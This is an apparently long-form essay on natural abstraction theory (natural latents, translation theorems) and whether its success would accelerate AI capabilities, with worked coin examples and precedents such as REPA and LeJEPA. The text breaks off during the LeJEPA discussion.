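# Would a successful theory of abstraction speed up AI capabilities? Judging the risk, publishing and funding

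## What the theory claims and why its success might be dangerous

A theory of abstraction explains mathematically which compact summaries of the world learners find, and why. A learner here is anything that builds a model of its surroundings from observations, such as a child, a mouse or a neural network. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, want such a theory because it might let them find and use the concepts inside an AI. But people who want more capable AI and have no interest in safety could also use a working theory.

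The standard example of an abstraction comes from a box of gas. Molecules collide constantly, and every collision multiplies an observer's uncertainty about their velocities. Within a short time, nearly everything the observer knew about individual molecules stops helping with prediction, but the total energy, the number of particles and the volume of the box still help. John Wentworth, the alignment researcher who developed most of the work on the subject, stresses in *The Plan* (2025) that this list does not depend on who is looking. A superintelligence would end up with the same three numbers as a physics student, because the chaos in the gas, much more than the observer's mind, determines which information stays useful.

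A gas is about the easiest case, and a computer chip is a more ordinary one. Engineers ignore the electrons and track voltages, then ignore the exact voltages and reason about logic gates. This nearly always works, but occasionally the details they ignored affect how the chip behaves.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth bets that much of the world resembles the gas. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world allows small high-level summaries, and that many different learners arrive at the same ones. In *Natural Abstractions*, a long outside review of the work, Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan (2023) split the hypothesis into two claims that people tend to treat as one. The universality hypothesis is that many learners converge on similar abstractions. The redundant information hypothesis is that the right way to describe natural abstractions mathematically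 is as functions of information that the world stores in many places at once. Universality could be true even if redundancy is the wrong way to describe the abstractions.

Universality allows different learners to know different concepts, as long as the set of candidate concepts is roughly discrete. Someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but will learn it from a few examples. A spinning gear has a rotational velocity and a temperature. Different learners may track one or the other, but the hypothesis predicts that few will track an arbitrary blend of the two.

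The evidence for convergence is decent but mixed. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must have mostly narrowed down the candidate meanings before they hear the word. The paper also cites the success of merging separate neural networks. Against convergence, Jenner and colleagues list experiments in which networks developed features that other networks lacked. In one, networks with the same architecture, trained on data in the same order, still learned different representations.

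The gear's rotational velocity is redundant information because you can estimate it from any small patch of the gear, whereas the velocity of a single atom is recorded almost nowhere else. Interactions in physics are local and mostly noisy, so a fact about one place reaches a distant place only if every step in between keeps an accurate copy. Most facts are lost along the way, and distant learners have reason to care only about the ones that aren't.

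### Natural latents

Wentworth and his co-author David Lorell turned redundancy into a definition. It applies to a system split into two parts, X1 and X2, such as two well-separated chunks of the gas. A latent variable, Λ (lambda), is a quantity in the observer's model that is inferred rather than measured directly. Λ is a natural latent over the two parts if it meets two conditions.

One condition is mediation. Once you know Λ, neither part tells you anything more about the other:

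I(X1;X2|Λ) ≈ 0

The expression I(A;B|C) is conditional mutual information, the number of bits that A still tells you about B when you already know C. The other condition is redundancy, which says that either part alone is enough to work out Λ:

H(Λ|X1) ≈ 0 and H(Λ|X2) ≈ 0

Here H(A|B) is conditional entropy, the number of bits of uncertainty left about A once you know B, and "≈ 0" means "no more than some small error ε". Temperature meets both conditions because you can determine it from either chunk of gas and, once you know it, the detailed state of one chunk gives you almost no further information about the other's.

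That is the stronger form of redundancy, from the paper of September 2025. Wentworth and Lorell's March 2025 version used a weaker one, in which you can drop any one part without losing information about Λ. For two parts it reads:

I(Λ;X2|X1) ≈ 0 and I(Λ;X1|X2) ≈ 0

The stronger form implies the weaker, since X2 cannot remove more uncertainty about Λ than remains once X1 is known. The converse fails for a given Λ. For example, the temperature paired with a fair coin flip still passes the weaker test, because neither chunk of gas contains any information about the flip, but it fails the stronger test by one bit.

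The two forms differ more when there are many parts. In the paper's example, a photograph of a bicycle, the weaker form requires that you can still tell the bicycle's colour when any one pixel is covered, and the stronger form requires that you can tell it from any one small patch. In the post that accompanied the September paper, Wentworth and Lorell say they switched to the stronger form because the weaker one gave less satisfying guarantees and added an awkward caveat to every result. A 2025 proof that a latent of the weaker kind always implies the existence of one of the stronger kind, with a bounded increase in error, contained an invalid step. A machine-checked proof replaced it in 2026, with a looser bound.

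The definition is useful because of a theorem about translation. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make identical predictions about X1 and X2 but explain them with different latents, each of which satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell show that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, exactly when hers is a natural latent.

The argument is short enough to give. Call Alice's latent Λᴬ and Bob's Λᴮ. Uncertainty about Λᴬ given Λᴮ is at most what remains after you also look at X1, plus what X1 adds:

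H(Λᴬ|Λᴮ) ≤ H(Λᴬ|X1) + I(Λᴬ;X1|Λᴮ)

X2 nearly determines Λᴬ, so almost any information X1 gives about Λᴬ is also information about X2. By mediation, X1 gives almost no information about X2 once Λᴮ is known. In symbols, the last term is at most I(X1;X2|Λᴮ) + H(Λᴬ|X2). Everything on the right is small, so Bob's latent nearly determines Alice's.

In the other direction, Bob can use either X1 or X2 itself as his latent, because each trivially mediates between the two. Alice's guarantee covers those choices only if each part alone determines her latent, which is the redundancy condition.

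The theorem still holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met, which matters because hardly anything in practice is exact. The paper gives the example of a coin of unknown bias, flipped in two batches of 1,000. The two batches nearly always have the same median, with 0.058 bits of uncertainty left on average. By the theorem, the bias then determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

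The theory also has limits, because a natural latent need not exist for a given pair of parts. An exact one exists only when some quantity computed from X1 always equals some quantity computed from X2, and the parts are independent once you know that value. Whether one exists also depends on how you divide the system into parts. Jenner and colleagues give the example of two particles that are always on the same side of zero. Their two positions contain redundant information, but the redundancy disappears if you describe the particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them, as physicists often do. So the theorem applies only once Alice and Bob have agreed on how to divide the system.

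### What success would consist of

Wentworth calls natural latents arguably the only rigorous foothold on the core problem so far, and says that looking for the next one was his main work in 2025. He divides what remains into two parts.

The territory-first prong is about which physical systems have which summaries. The gas story belongs here because it is nearly all about molecules rather than minds. So does the telephone theorem, an earlier result that information must be approximately conserved to travel a long way. Natural latents specify which information a summary has to carry, but they are much less informative about how to represent it or about the laws that relate high-level quantities, such as the gas laws or the rules for electronic circuits. Wentworth wants to know what general form such laws take and how to work them out efficiently from the low level. He also wants a way to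 produce a realistic low-level state from a high-level description.

The mind-first prong studies how trained networks come to hold their summaries. Researchers would train networks of several designs on images or video of real physical systems, then search inside them for regularities in how patterns in the data end up in the weights. If someone could find the rule for how structure gets stored without first knowing what the structure is, they could use any trained network to discover natural abstractions in the world. Wentworth says this prong is much less developed. He thinks it probably needs singular learning theory, a mathematical treatment of which solutions a network's learning process favours. A commenter on his post replies that the basic version of that theory models a learner that can compare every possible setting of the weights, while real training only searches locally, and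 that this difference determines which solutions a network can reach.

*Condensation* (Abram Demski, 2025) presents another candidate, Sam Eisenstat's theory of concept formation. It has similar aims and methods to Wentworth's mathematics, and it approaches latent variables by asking how to encode information. The worry about capabilities would apply to any of these theories that worked.

### What alignment researchers hope to do with it

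The most direct hope is that the theory would help with interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Jenner and colleagues report Wentworth's view that the hard part is matching a network's internals to things in the world, and that you can't do this well without knowing what form those things take. A second use is translation between systems. If a person and an AI both have natural latents over the same parts of the world, then by the theorem each can in principle express the other's concept. The theory could also help with definitions. People value high-level things like music and apples, not arrangements of particles, so a formal account of an agent with values needs an account of high-level things. A good theory might even supply a test for proposed definitions of "agency". Wentworth's plan combines these uses. Researchers would look through an AI's concepts for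 a suitable target, then redirect the AI's internal search process towards it.

How much of this would work is disputed. Jenner and colleagues think abstraction is an important direction for alignment, but they doubt that a formal theory would speed up the whole field, and they don't see the gap in current interpretability research that Wentworth sees. A commenter on Wentworth's 2025 plan objects that concepts such as love and humour may depend on how human minds are built. If so, an AI might share our concept of temperature but lack the concepts we most need to point at.

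### The worry

The case for danger is simple, and Wentworth himself has voiced a version of it about sharing his work. It runs as follows.

1. A theory of good summaries tells you what a learner should learn.
2. Learners built on that theory would learn more from less.
3. Other people would build such learners without doing the safety work.

If all three hold, success brings powerful unsafe AI closer.

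The first premise is close to the theory's purpose. A natural latent is the smallest variable that carries all the information one part of the world gives about another, and Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a system which must predict one part from another through a narrow channel will tend to settle on it. Engineers could treat that variable as a target for training. There are already people ready to use such a result, because a branch of machine learning called representation learning studies how to turn raw data into internal descriptions useful for later tasks. Jenner and colleagues note that one of its methods, the deterministic information bottleneck, has much the same motivation as the redundancy idea.

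The second premise is the weakest. The example of babies supports it somewhat, because a learner that already has the right categories needs very few labels. But the theorems so far specify which information matters but mostly not how to compute it. The universality hypothesis also weakens the premise. If learners converge on natural abstractions by default, today's networks are already finding them, and a theory would largely describe what they would learn anyway. Any gain would then have to come from learning these abstractions with less data or computation, or from learning ones that current training misses, which is possible but doesn't follow from the hypothesis.

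Charlie Steiner's *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* (2023) contains a close parallel to the third premise. Suppose your alignment strategy needs a system that copes with unusual inputs, so you work on robustness. Someone else can use your robustness work to build a system that performs well in new domains and ignore the rest of your strategy. They need not be malicious, because intermediate goals like robustness are useful to many people.

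### Three meanings of "dual-use"

People often call research like this "dual-use", but Steiner points out that they mean different things by the term. In ordinary speech, a dual-use technology can itself be used for good or harm, as nuclear technology can produce electricity or bombs. People in alignment often use the term for anything that advances both alignment and capabilities, usually judged by local measures of each. Steiner pictures research as the technology tree in a strategy game, where each discovery puts others within reach, and some branches end in superintelligent AI that goes well while others end in superintelligent AI that goes badly. Steiner calls a result dual-use if it is an important prerequisite for both good and bad technologies further along the tree.

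The technology-tree sense of "dual-use" is the one that fits a theory of abstraction, so from here on a "dual-use result" means a prerequisite both for safer AI and for more powerful unsafe AI. The ordinary sense hardly applies to a theorem about conditional independence, which does no good or harm by itself. Local measures could miss such a theorem too, since it might not affect any measure of safety or capability for years and still turn out to be the step that both depended on.

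Steiner distinguishes two kinds of dual-use alignment work, which helps identify the parts of the theory to worry about. Some work is dual-use because alignment is itself a useful capability. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs and which companies wanted for much the same reason as its inventors did. Other work, like the robustness research, is dual-use because the tools it develops for alignment also have other uses. Most of the theory of abstraction is of this second kind. But Steiner also thinks that abstract work on what it means for an AI to be aligned with human values is less useful to outsiders. By that reasoning, far fewer people building products would want a formal definition of "having values" than an efficient, general method for working out a system's high-level laws.

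## How a theorem could become a better learning system

Before a theorem about natural latents could make an AI more capable, someone would have to add what the mathematics leaves out, mainly a way to compute the latents and a way to choose the parts of the world they connect. Engineers could use the latents in at least four ways. They could reward a network for learning them, design its architecture or choose its data around them, use them to find and repair faults in a trained network, or build a model of the world directly out of them. A toy example shows the goal of all four approaches and why the gains might be small.

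### A coin with two possible biases

A coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and the two biases are equally likely. Someone flips it 22 times. The first 11 results are X1, the next 11 are X2, and the bias is Λ.

Once you know the bias, the first batch gives you no more information about the second, so mediation holds exactly. Redundancy very nearly holds, because a majority vote within one batch picks the wrong bias only when six or more of the 11 flips land on the unlikely side, which happens about 0.03% of the time. On average, you have H(Λ|X1) ≈ 0.0015 bits of uncertainty about the bias left after seeing one batch. So the bias is a very good natural latent over the two batches.

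Now suppose a learner wants to predict the next flip by looking up the latest batch in a table. Without a summary, the table needs a cell for each of the 2,048 possible sequences of 11 flips, but with the majority vote as a summary it needs only two. The learner loses only about 0.0001 bits of accuracy per prediction by using the small table, when even someone who knew the bias would face 0.47 bits of uncertainty about each flip. The small table also fills up much faster, because each cell gets half of all the data. Any particular sequence of six heads and five tails comes up about once in 340,000 batches, so a learner with the big table would wait a very long time to find out what usually follows it.

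The hope behind all four routes is that a theory could make the two-cell summary of a street scene or a protein as easy to find as a coin's. Learners would then need much less data.

But an ordinary learner does well on the coin without any theory. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 90% bias by nine and each tail divides them by nine, so k heads in 11 flips give odds of 9^(2k−11) to 1, whatever their order. A network can compute this with a single hidden unit and 11 equal weights. Because every flip is equally informative, training the network to predict the next flip pushes all 11 weights in the same direction, and it ends up with the head count, which has 12 possible values. The theory would cut those 12 values to 2, but ordinary training has already cut the 2,048 possible sequences to 12, so there is little left to gain.

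### Rewarding natural latents in training

The most obvious route is to turn the definition into a training objective. An engineer would add a component that reads the data and outputs a candidate Λ, then train it to make this sum small:

I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(Λ|X1) + H(Λ|X2)

The first term is the failure of mediation, and the other two are the failures of redundancy. You need both kinds, because each has a trivial solution on its own. Here is how five candidates do on the coin, in bits:

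| Candidate summary | Mediation error | Uncertainty given first batch | Uncertainty given second batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0.997 | 0 | 0 |
| The whole first batch | 0 | 0 | 5.16 |
| Number of heads in the first batch | 0 | 0 | 1.92 |
| Majority vote in the first batch | 0.002 | 0 | 0.005 |
| The bias | 0 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |

The head count, which ordinary training finds, is not a natural latent, because you can't work out how many heads came up in one batch by looking at the other. But it does contain a natural latent, the bias. By the translation theorem, any variable that mediates between these batches must determine the bias to within about 0.003 bits. So the new objective would differ from ordinary training mostly by discarding extra detail. Here that is about two bits, which hardly help to predict anything outside the first batch.

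To use the objective on images, the engineer would have to estimate each term from samples, since nobody can write down the probability distribution of photographs. They would also need a reason to prefer it to existing objectives, two of which are very similar to it.

One is the information bottleneck. It compresses X1 into a summary T while trying to keep whatever T tells you about X2. In the deterministic version, which Jenner and colleagues compared to the redundancy idea, you minimise

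H(T) − β I(T;X2)

where β sets how many bits of summary you will pay for a bit of prediction. On the coin, a moderate β gives you the majority vote. A very large β gives you the whole head count, since a batch with ten heads is very slightly stronger evidence than a batch with eight. The natural latent conditions have no such dial, and when a good natural latent exists they explain why the dial hardly matters over a fair range. That is a nice thing to know, but an engineer who tries several values of β and keeps the best one gets most of the benefit without knowing it.

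The other is multi-view self-supervised learning. Self-supervised methods make training problems out of unlabelled data, and multi-view methods do it with two versions of the same item, such as two halves of a document or two distortions of one photograph. *Contrastive learning, multi-view redundancy, and linear models* (Tosh, Krishnamurthy and Hsu, 2020) analysed a popular method of this sort. The learner is given two views, which come from the same item half the time and from unrelated items the other half, and has to tell which. A perfect learner would compute how much more often the two views occur together than they would by chance.

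Why should that game teach the learner anything useful? Suppose you want to predict some label Y, and you could do it nearly as well from either view alone as from both. Let ε1 and ε2 be the average squared errors that you add by using only the first view or only the second. Tosh and colleagues show that you can then predict the second view from the first, predict the label from that, and add an error of at most

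ε1 + 2√(ε1ε2) + ε2

If each view falls short by 0.01, this indirect method falls short by at most 0.04. They also prove that a weighted sum of the entries in a representation learned from the pairing game can predict the label nearly optimally.

Both natural latent conditions appear in this work, five years before Wentworth and Lorell's paper. The errors ε1 and ε2 are small whenever I(Y;X2|X1) and I(Y;X1|X2) are small, which is the weaker redundancy condition from Wentworth and Lorell's March 2025 version with a label in place of the latent. For mediation, Tosh and colleagues consider a hidden variable that makes the two views independent. They show that if it takes k values, k numbers per view are enough for a perfect representation, even if the learner doesn't know the hidden variable exists.

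You can check this on the coin, where k is 2. Let a(x) be the probability that the bias is 90% given batch x, and b(x) the probability that it is 10%. Then the ratio that a perfect learner computes is

p(x1,x2) / (p(x1)p(x2)) = 2[a(x1)a(x2) + b(x1)b(x2)]

So two numbers per batch are enough, and they can be the learner's beliefs about the bias. A 2020 method recovers this example's natural latent without using the theory.

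The theory would add the translation guarantee, which matters a great deal for alignment but doesn't make the learner perform any better. Engineers could also use the theory to choose which views to train on, which would be a real gain in capability. At present, a person has to decide that two crops of a photograph make a sensible pair. However, the published theorems take the division into X1 and X2 as given, as the older work does.

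A further gain might come from separating concepts. Jenner and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that the mathematics defined all the redundant information in a system at once, but not the individual pieces of it. An objective built on it would produce a single representation containing both a gear's speed and its temperature, without separating the two. A branch of representation learning called disentanglement already tries to make such separations, and a theorem about where to make them would interest researchers in that field. But nobody has that theorem, and the existing parts of the theory would add little to the methods above.

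Objectives written in bits may also be the wrong target. Many researchers explained the success of the pairing game by the mutual information it preserves. Tosh and colleagues cite later work that raises doubts about this explanation, partly because mutual information is hard to measure. An engineer who optimised natural latent scores directly might run into the same problem.

### Designing the network and its data around them

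Engineers could also leave the objective unchanged and make it hard for the network to learn anything except natural latents. Suppose half of a network sees the first batch of flips, the other half must predict the second batch, and a one-bit connection joins them. The best bit to send is whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. This design relies on the fact that a natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the parts.

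Wentworth and Lorell also prove that a natural latent is the largest variable you can recover from each part alone. They therefore expect that systems that must cope with losing any single input will track the latent. This suggests a different design, in which you hide inputs at random during training to encourage this. Engineers already do so when they blank out patches of an image and train a network to fill them in.

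The theory would improve on current practice only if engineers could use it to decide, before training starts, which parts of the data to put on either side of a connection and how wide to make the connection. Wentworth and Lorell's example of 1,000 rolls of a die of unknown bias gives a small hint about the first decision. The error bound in their theorem grows with the number of parts, so it is poor if you treat every roll as a separate part and much better if you treat the rolls as two chunks of 500. So it seems wise to work with a few large chunks, but this is advice about the bound in a proof and may not carry over to how well a network learns.

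There is even less guidance on width. Wentworth has claimed in lecture slides that, empirically, you can choose chunks of the world so that their summaries have few dimensions. Jenner and colleagues agree that our universe has summaries like this, but object that no theorem shows it and that Wentworth had once called the claim "basically proven". He conceded the point. He had assumed, from his intuitions about physics, that the exact constraints in his theorems would be low-dimensional, and he now thinks this is arguably false in general. A network designer therefore has to guess the width, and will lose information that matters if the guess is too narrow or end up with an ordinary network if it is too wide.

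Choosing the data may be more practical, because it changes nothing else in the training process. A network that keeps what two views share will keep all of it. Two frames of video taken a second apart share the dog, the lawn and the light, while two photographs of the same dog in different places share little besides the dog. Engineers could use a theory that predicted which latents a data set supports to decide which pairs to collect.

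A theorem could also help AI companies decide when to stop collecting data. A single flip leaves you with 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the coin's bias, three flips leave 0.14, and eleven leave 0.0015. If all you want is the bias, a twelfth flip adds almost nothing, and you would learn more by flipping a different coin. Companies that train on enormous data sets would like to know which of their examples add equally little. You can calculate this for the coin because you know the probability model behind the flips. For text or video, you would need a law of learning that predicts what a given network will extract from given data, and that belongs to the less developed half of Wentworth's programme.

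### Finding and repairing faults

The third route is interpretability. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* uses an example to explain how the theorem would help someone looking inside a network. Alice believes a list of numbers came from repeated rolls of one biased die. Bob's model is a large neural network that makes the same predictions as Alice but is a mess inside. In Alice's model, the first 100 numbers are independent of the next 100 given the die's bias, and she can estimate that bias from either set.

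A researcher now examines the network's activations, the internal values it computes. If some of them mediate between the two sets of numbers, they must encode the bias, and perhaps other things too. If some of them can be estimated from either set alone, the bias must contain nearly all the information in them, though they might contain less than the bias does, such as only how often the die lands on 1 or 2. Activations that meet both conditions are equivalent to Alice's bias, so the researcher has found her concept inside a network that nobody designed to contain it.

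Engineers could use the same tests for debugging. Suppose a training fault causes a network that predicts coin flips to use only the first three flips of each batch. Its internal summary would leave about 0.14 bits of the information shared between batches unexplained, while a sound summary would leave almost none. An engineer who measured this would know that the summary was missing something, and could look for the other eight flips and retrain the network. If tools like this worked on large networks, each repair might take hours instead of weeks, and the next model would arrive sooner.

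Someone first needs a method for searching a network's activations, which can number in the billions, for the few that pass. They also need a way to change a faulty concept without damaging others, and richer concepts than the bias of a die. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes natural latents as a fairly low-level tool and says that everyday concepts like cars and trees probably combine several latents under different conditions. When it was written, even a fairly simple model of clusters was still work in progress.

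Even with all that in place, this route probably favours safety. Anyone could have caught the three-flip fault by noticing that the network's predictions were worse than they should be. Engineers who want better performance can usually measure it, and they can often fix a problem with more data without learning what was wrong inside the network. But someone who wants to know what an AI is aiming at has to match its internals to things in the world even when its behaviour looks perfect. The theory would help engineers mainly with faults that are hard to detect by testing, such as a network giving right answers for a reason that will stop holding next year.

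### Building a world model directly

The last and most ambitious route is to build a world model from the theory, rather than hope that a network develops a good one. A world model is a system's internal model of its surroundings, which it can use to predict the results of different actions. Engineers would divide the world into parts, find the natural latents over them, learn the laws that connect the latents, and let the system plan with those. The system would fill in low-level detail only when it needed some.

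The benefit would be planning over long periods with little compute, and one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples shows how this could work. A Markov chain is a process whose next state depends only on its current one. In some chains, after enough steps, one component of the state has almost certainly stayed the same while the rest has been thoroughly scrambled. Wentworth and Lorell expect this constant component to be a natural latent between the early state and the late one. A planner that used it could skip the steps in between and carry only that component forward.

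Something similar might help with simulation. Under one of Wentworth's earlier definitions, redundant information is whatever survives when you repeatedly pick a variable and redraw it at random, given all the others. Jenner and colleagues observe that this procedure is nearly identical to Gibbs sampling, a standard method for drawing examples from a complicated distribution. People who use Gibbs sampling want the examples to stop depending on the starting point quickly, and redundant information is the part of the starting point that fades slowly. So if you could find the redundant quantity, you could in principle redraw it directly instead of waiting for it to change.

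This route needs nearly everything the theory lacks. The translation theorem covers one latent over one way of dividing the world into parts, but a world model needs thousands of latents, the laws relating them, and a method for recovering details from them. These are the open problems on the territory-first side of Wentworth's plan.

It also needs an account of scale. Jenner and colleagues complain that the older theorems concern the limit of infinite distance, while useful abstractions apply at intermediate distances. A gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away, but that information is lost in noise before it reaches another galaxy. Wentworth agreed, and said that finite cases had turned out harder than he expected. The 2025 theorem answers part of this objection, since it applies to any two finite parts and gives explicit error bounds. A planner still can't learn from it whether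 abstraction comes in distinct levels or changes gradually.

The field already has methods for this too. Tosh and colleagues mention work in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, that uses self-supervised methods to recover the hidden state of an environment from what the system observes. A theory of abstraction would have to outperform these methods to speed up capabilities.

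### Obstacles on every route

The theorems describe information and not how anything encodes it, which is a problem for all four routes. Jenner and colleagues illustrate this with a one-way permutation, a function that shuffles its inputs so that each has its own output. It is easy to compute but practically impossible to undo. If you know the output, you have complete information about the input in the mathematical sense, because only one input could have produced it. But in practice you know nothing useful about the input, since working backwards would take more computing power than anyone has.

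An objective written in bits gives these cases the same score. A network could score perfectly while storing its natural latents in a form so scrambled that its own later layers couldn't use them. This is unlikely, because a network trained on a task has to use its own summaries, but the theorems leave open how the latents are encoded. The older work does address encoding. Tosh and colleagues prove that you can read the label off their representation with a weighted sum, and the natural latent theorems include no comparable result.

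Wentworth fully accepted this objection. He replied in 2023 that it had been his main focus over the previous month and would probably remain so. A solution would affect the risk because it would help both alignment researchers, who need to read a network's concepts, and engineers, who need networks that can use them.

The choice of variables causes a different problem, which the coin example also shows. If you replace the second batch with a record of which flips differed from the first batch, you lose no information, because you can still reconstruct both batches. But two flips of the same coin differ 18% of the time whether the bias is 90% or 10%, so you can't learn anything about the bias from the new record alone. Redundancy now fails by a full bit. So the bias can stop being a natural latent when the same facts are described differently.

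Wentworth thinks physics settles the matter. He argues that things interact with their neighbours, so the world is already divided into local patches, and no creature receives sense data that mixes five distant patches together. How you describe the inside of each patch doesn't affect the result. Jenner was only partly persuaded, because describing many particles by their centre of mass mixes distant ones together and still seems reasonable. He also noted that a long series of small local changes of description can add up to one that isn't local.

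For capabilities, Wentworth's answer seems good enough in some domains but weak in others. Video comes with places and times, so engineers have an obvious way to divide it. In a large computer program, a line in one file may depend on a line in another a million characters away, so distance in the text is a poor guide to which parts interact.

Computation is another obstacle, because in the general case even writing an abstraction down can be infeasible. Jenner and colleagues quote Wentworth's example of small patches of wood in a chair. Recording how the patches in one part of the chair depend on those in another takes a table whose size is the number of states of a patch raised to the power of the number of patches. With ten states and a hundred patches, that is 10^100.

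Wentworth's response was to look for special structure. According to the telephone theorem, information survives over long distances only if some quantity is exactly equal in both places. You can search for such equalities by solving equations, which is often hard but much easier than summing over every possible state of the chair. Jenner and colleagues doubt that the theorem achieves as much as this suggests. The ordinary learner in the coin example also avoids the big table, though without any guarantee, and neural networks routinely succeed at problems where the exact calculation is out of reach. A theory would help engineers only if it led to a faster or more reliable search than gradient descent, the standard training method. A commenter on the review similarly objects that a theory of what all minds learn needs to cover how much data and computation the learning takes.

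### Which results would matter most

The obstacles differ between kinds of result, so it makes little sense to call the whole theory safe or dangerous. The published theorems mostly concern translation, and an engineer who read them would still have to do nearly all the work of turning them into a better learning system. But an efficient method for finding natural latents in raw data would, by definition, overcome the obstacle of excessive computation, and probably the other two obstacles as well. Engineers could apply it on three of the four routes at once. In the table below, "direct" means that a competent outsider could try the result in a training run or on an existing network without much further research.

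| Type of result | Route to capabilities | Route to safety |
|---|---|---|
| **Translation guarantee:** conditions under which one learner's concept must be present in another's | **Indirect.** It compares two models that already predict equally well and improves neither. An outsider would still need a usable encoding, a choice of parts and a way to search. | **Fairly direct.** It tells researchers when a human concept must be present in a network, though not how to read it. |
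| **Search algorithm:** an efficient method that finds natural latents in data or in a network | **Direct.** Engineers could use what it finds as training targets, as a guide to choosing data, or for debugging. The gain depends on how far it beats ordinary training. | **Direct.** Researchers could list a network's concepts and compare them with people's. They would still have to decide which concept an AI should aim at. |
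| **Law of how networks learn:** a rule linking data, architecture and training to what ends up in the weights | **Direct if it predicts** what a network will learn, because engineers could then choose data and architecture before paying for training. **Indirect if it only describes** how a finished network stores what it knows. | **Fairly direct in both forms.** A description of storage helps researchers read networks. A prediction could warn them about unwanted concepts, but it would have to cover goals as well to warn them about unwanted aims. |

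## What past transfers from theory to capabilities show

Engineers have already tried approaches similar to several of these routes, and their results are some evidence of whether the worry is justified. Some ideas about representations have cut training times enormously, while others took years of work and did little to improve anyone's models.

### Copying another network's features

Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Yu, Kwak and colleagues (2024) argue in *Representation Alignment for Generation* that these models are slow to train largely because they have to learn good internal features by themselves. They compared the features of a large diffusion model, SiT-XL/2, with those of DINOv2, an image encoder trained on unlabelled pictures. The resemblance grew with larger diffusion models and longer training, but it was still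 weak after 7 million training steps.

They measured the resemblance with a score that Minyoung Huh and colleagues had introduced earlier the same year in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Huh and colleagues argue that networks converge on similar representations as they improve, which is close to the universality hypothesis, so this case bears on the theory of abstraction more directly than most.

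If the diffusion model is slowly heading towards DINOv2's features anyway, why not push it there? The method, REPA (short for representation alignment), adds the resemblance to the training objective:

L = L_denoising − λ × (average similarity over patches)

For each patch of an image, REPA compares the diffusion model's features for the noisy version with DINOv2's features for the clean one. The weight on this comparison, λ, is usually 0.5. REPA uses DINOv2 only during training.

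Yu and colleagues correctly report a speed-up of more than 17.5 times, but this is the most favorable of several comparisons in their results. They score image quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones, so lower is better. "Guidance" in the table is a common technique for improving images at generation time, and an epoch is one pass through the training data.

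| Model | Without REPA | With REPA | Training saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiT-XL/2, no guidance | FID 8.3 after 7 million steps | FID 7.9 after 400,000 steps | 17.5 times |
| DiT-XL/2, no guidance | FID 9.6 after 7 million steps | FID 9.6 after 850,000 steps | 8.2 times |
| SiT-XL/2, with guidance | FID 2.06 after 1,400 epochs | FID 1.96 after 200 epochs | 7 times |

These ratios are large partly because progress late in training is so slow. The ordinary SiT-XL/2 has an FID of 17.2 after 400,000 steps and needs another 6.6 million to reach 8.3, so even a moderately better model looks like a huge saving of training time. The ratios also leave out the compute used to train DINOv2, which somebody else had already trained. Still, going from 17.2 to 7.9 in the same number of steps is a big improvement.

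The explanation of why REPA works came after the method, and the first explanation was mostly wrong. Yu and colleagues had tried a handful of encoders and found that those better at classifying images made better teachers. In *What matters for Representation Alignment*, Singh, Leng and colleagues (2025) tried 27. An encoder's classification accuracy correlated only weakly with its value as a teacher (0.26 in absolute value), while measures of spatial structure, such as how much more alike nearby patches are than distant ones, had correlations of around 0.85 or higher. One encoder with 82.8% accuracy gave an FID of 32.3, while a much smaller one with 53.1% accuracy gave a better FID of 21.0. Even SIFT and HOG, hand-designed image features from 1999 and 2005, helped somewhat. Singh and colleagues used the finding about spatial structure to improve REPA by changing fewer than four lines of code.

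In *Supply the Global, Supervise the Local*, Ji, Quiroga-Sandoval and colleagues (2026) split each patch's features into the average over the whole image and the patch's difference from that average. REPA's benefit came mainly from the differences. This weakens the case for seeing REPA as a success for natural latents, because the average is the part that all the patches share. When Ji and colleagues kept REPA and also gave the model the average as an extra input, SiT-XL/2 reached its published 7-million-step score within 100,000 steps. The comparison is slightly uneven, since a second network has to supply the average at generation time.

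REPA also has a limit that people found by experiment, though a theory might have predicted it. *REPA Works Until It Doesn't* (2025) reports that switching REPA off after 400,000 steps gives better images than leaving it on, but switching it off after 100,000 gives worse ones. Early in training, copying the encoder and removing noise pull the network's weights in similar directions, but later they pull in opposite ones. A year and a half after REPA came out, *Motif-Video 2B* (2026) described a video generator trained in the same way, with REPA on for the first three stages and then turned off.

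Researchers keep finding small improvements. *Beyond Point-Wise Matching* (2026) reports an FID of 7.17 after 400,000 steps, against 7.52 for the version by Singh and colleagues and 7.9 for the original. *We Have Been Interpreting Diffusion Transformer Backbone Behaviors Wrong* (2026) measures how many of the network's layers do preparatory work and uses the result to decide where to apply REPA, but it leaves the question of why REPA works to future research.

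The second premise of the argument for danger was that learners built on a theory of good summaries would learn more from less. The obvious reply was that networks converge on those summaries anyway. REPA weakens that reply by showing that guiding a network to good features early can save most of the training, even if the network would eventually have reached them on its own. But this took no theory of what the good features were, because researchers could copy them from a network that already had them. The more networks converge, the easier this copying becomes, and the more a theory of abstraction would have to offer before engineers preferred it to copying from a network they can download for free.

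### A theorem that became a training method

LeJEPA is a better precedent for the worry, because it started with a theorem. It belongs to a family of methods called joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which train an encoder so that its output for one view of an image can predict its output for another. The encoder can achieve this trivially by giving every image the same output, which is known as collapse. Engineers had prevented collapse with tricks that they understood poorly and had to tune carefully.

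Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, asked instead how an encoder's outputs should be distributed if you don't yet know what you will use them for. Their answer is an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with the same spread in every direction.

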